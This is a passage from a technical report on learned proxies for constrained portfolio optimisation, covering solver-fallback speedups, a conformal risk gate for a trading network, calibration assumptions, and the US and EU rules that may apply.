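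### What fallback would cost NeuralEF

NeuralEF handled 343,760 problems a second in half precision on one A100 graphics processor. Chatigny and colleagues compared it with an ordinary optimiser run in three ways: on a single processor thread, as 23 processes on the same processor, and in a version written to solve huge batches on the A100.

If the proxy is G times as fast as the solver and a share f of the problems goes back, the combined system is

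1 / (1/G + f)

times as fast as the solver alone. The table applies this to the published speeds, using the same solver for the comparison and for the fallback. It ignores the small cost of the checks.

| Solver | Problems a second | No fallback | 1% sent back | 10% sent back | 26% sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread | 559 | 615 | 86 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 23 processes | 10,378 | 33 | 25 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
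| Batched, on the A100 | 111,479 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The last column uses the share of test answers that broke the volatility limit. Class caps could raise that share to as much as 41%, which would lower the three gains to 2.4, 2.3 and 1.4. A faster network would hardly help, because even if it took no time, the network with solver fallback could be at most 1/0.26 = 3.8 times as fast as the solver alone.

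The 26% comes from single-precision tests, in which NeuralEF handled only 128,950 problems a second, 1.16 times the speed of the batched solver. With 26% of problems sent back to the solver, the combined system would run at 0.89 times the solver's speed, so it would be quicker to use the solver for every problem.

The actual computing time could be longer or shorter than these figures suggest. The problems sent back to the solver tend to have more assets, so they probably take longer than average to solve. The batched solver reaches its top speed only when it solves 1.2 million problems at once. At a fallback rate of 26%, the system would have to process 4.6 million problems to fill one such batch, a delay that is acceptable in a simulation but not in live trading.

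Trying to repair answers before falling back to the solver should save a lot of computation, because most of NeuralEF's breaches seem to be small. Proportional repair can handle the class caps. Volatility breaches take longer to repair, because finding the anchor usually requires running the first of the optimiser's two steps.

NeuralEF saves about 1.7 hours per billion problems compared with the batched solver, before counting any fallback, so it would need about 200 billion problems to recover its 336 hours of training. Chatigny and colleagues estimate that 4.2 billion problems are enough to offset the carbon emissions from training, but they compare against an ordinary processor.

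### A gate for a trading network

A network that trades directly, without imitating a solver, can have the same kind of check. Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026), in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, tested one on a network that divides money among nine US sector funds and cash. Each day the network proposes a portfolio, and a language model scores the news for signs of stress in the economy, in funding markets and in each sector. Fixed formulas turn the scores into an ellipsoid of possible next-day returns, with a centre m, a shape matrix S and a radius ρ. The largest loss of a portfolio w over that set is

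−m′w + ρ√(w′Sw),

which takes about as much computing as a volatility. If this loss is within the day's budget, the trade goes ahead. If not, a cone solver finds a nearby portfolio that meets the budget along with limits on turnover and volatility.

The test covered 2019 to 2023, and the figures are averages over the five years.

| Strategy | Days over the loss budget | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
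|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.05% | 12.7% | 1.13 |
| Gate | 0% | 11.7% | 1.09 |
| Solver run every day | 0% | 10.9% | 1.04 |

Without the gate, the network exceeded the budget on 51 of 1,256 days. Average returns were one percentage point a year lower with the gate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175).

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the gate enforces the same budget that the test measures. The budget is also always at least 1.03 times the computed loss of the portfolio already held, so keeping yesterday's portfolio always passes. If market conditions stay the same, the computed loss can grow by 3% a day and double in 24 trading days. This lower limit on the budget may be why an equally weighted portfolio, which hardly trades, never exceeded the budget even without a gate.

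The gate tests only the loss budget, so a proposal within that budget goes ahead even if it exceeds the 25% volatility limit. The solver enforces the volatility limit, but it runs only on days when the gate calls it. A system that follows step 3 above would check both the budget and the volatility limit.

### What the calibration assumes

Zarei and colleagues set the radius by conformal prediction, a method that sizes a range of outcomes by ranking past errors. For each past day, they calculate how far the actual returns fell from the centre of that day's ellipsoid, allowing for its shape. They rank these distances for the days with similar news among the previous 504 trading days. If 60 days qualify, the radius is the 55th smallest distance.

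The method assumes that today's distance and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 61 values is equally likely. Today's distance is then equally likely to have any of the 61 ranks, so it is no larger than the radius with probability 55/61, or just over 90%. When it is within the radius, no portfolio can lose more than its computed worst loss. On the other days, about 25 a year, the method puts no limit on the loss.

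This assumption fails when market conditions change. The method groups days by their news to compare similar days, but a new kind of crisis has few precedents. When fewer than 60 days match, the method uses all of the previous two years, and most of those days may have been calm. The radius is then likely to be too small when losses are largest.

Problems that a simulation draws independently are exactly exchangeable. A developer could therefore use the same ranking to choose a safety margin for a proxy. Given 999 independent test problems, there is a 99% probability that the next problem's violation will be no larger than the 990th smallest violation in the test set.

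### When no portfolio qualifies

If the solver finds no portfolio that meets all the limits, Zarei and colleagues' system multiplies the loss budget by 1.25, then 1.5, then 2, and loosens the turnover and volatility limits at the same time. If the solver still finds none, the system moves the money into cash, consumer staples, utilities and health care.

The formulas suggest that the limits can conflict only if the volatility of yesterday's portfolio has risen above 25%, because keeping that portfolio always meets the loss budget and involves no turnover. The turnover limit lets the solver move about a quarter of the money in a day. If volatility has reached 40%, moving a quarter of every holding into cash lowers it only to 30%, which is still above 25%. The limits would therefore tend to loosen in a crisis. Zarei and colleagues do not report how often the limits loosened, and a record of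 each trade should include which budget it met.

If the volatility target is soft, the answer would be the least volatile portfolio. For a limit set by law or contract, the system should stop and ask a person which limit to loosen.

### Simulations, trades and dispatch

Individual constraint violations are acceptable in a simulation used only to estimate averages. Solving a random sample of the problems with the solver is enough to correct the bias, so users don't need to check and replace every answer.

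Good average performance does not protect someone who trades on one portfolio, because a single breach may violate a client's mandate. In power-grid dispatch, a breach may overload a line or leave demand unmet. But a single decision rarely needs a proxy, because the solver is fast enough. At 559 problems a second, it takes less than two milliseconds to choose a portfolio. On the 9,241-node grid, it takes about 70 milliseconds per problem on one processor, excluding setup time, based on figures from Klamkin and colleagues. Dispatch runs are five minutes apart. It is usually simpler to use the solver for the live decision and the proxy for the thousands of simulations that inform it.

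A system that relies on a proxy for live decisions needs enough solver capacity for the days with the most fallbacks. Zarei and colleagues' gate changed 1.6% of proposals in 2023 and 77.9% in 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the pandemic. If NeuralEF's fallback rate rose from the lower of these figures to the higher, its speedup over a single-threaded solver would drop from 57 times to 1.3 times. A rising fallback rate is also an early sign that the inputs are moving away from the training data.

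### Legal requirements

No rule discussed here is specifically about learned proxies, but several may apply to the organisations that use them.

In the United States, Rule 18f-4 limits the risk that investment funds take through derivatives. According to the SEC, which issued the rule, it covers mutual funds (except money market funds), exchange-traded funds, registered closed-end funds and business development companies. eCFR's *Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*, the government's online text of the rule as of 20 July 2026, states the limit in terms of value at risk (VaR), the loss that a fund has an estimated 1% chance of exceeding over 20 trading days. A fund's VaR may be at most twice that of a suitable reference portfolio or, if none exists, 20% of the fund's net assets. The limits are slightly higher for closed-end funds with preferred shares outstanding.

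If returns are normal and average zero, a VaR of 20% corresponds to an annual volatility of about 30%. A portfolio with a volatility of 12% would have a VaR of about 8%. This conversion is only a rough guide, because the rule requires funds to use at least three years of market data and to account for all significant risks, including those of options.

Funds must run the test at least once every business day, but the rule doesn't require a check before each trade. A fund over the limit must promptly return within it, and if that takes more than five business days, its derivatives risk manager must report to the board in writing. Funds must also run stress tests and compare the VaR model with actual results at least weekly, and keep records for five years. A fund whose derivatives exposure is at most 10% of its net assets is exempt from most of this if it has written policies for managing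 derivatives risk. The rule therefore wouldn't limit the VaR of a fund that used a proxy to choose ordinary shares and held no derivatives.

In April 2026, three US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replacing guidance that had been in place since 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends validating a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards, documenting its limitations and taking extra care when using it for a new purpose. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

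The guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. NeuralEF is a transformer but returns only portfolio weights, so it would probably be covered. The language model in Zarei and colleagues' system is generative, so it is not covered. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, which would include a check that adds up weights and compares the total with a cap. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

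The EU AI Act's most demanding requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed these requirements. For the uses listed in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas in Annex III. The original list also covers safety components in the supply of electricity, but not portfolio selection. A proxy that only chooses portfolios is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, but one that dispatches a power grid could be if it serves as a safety component.
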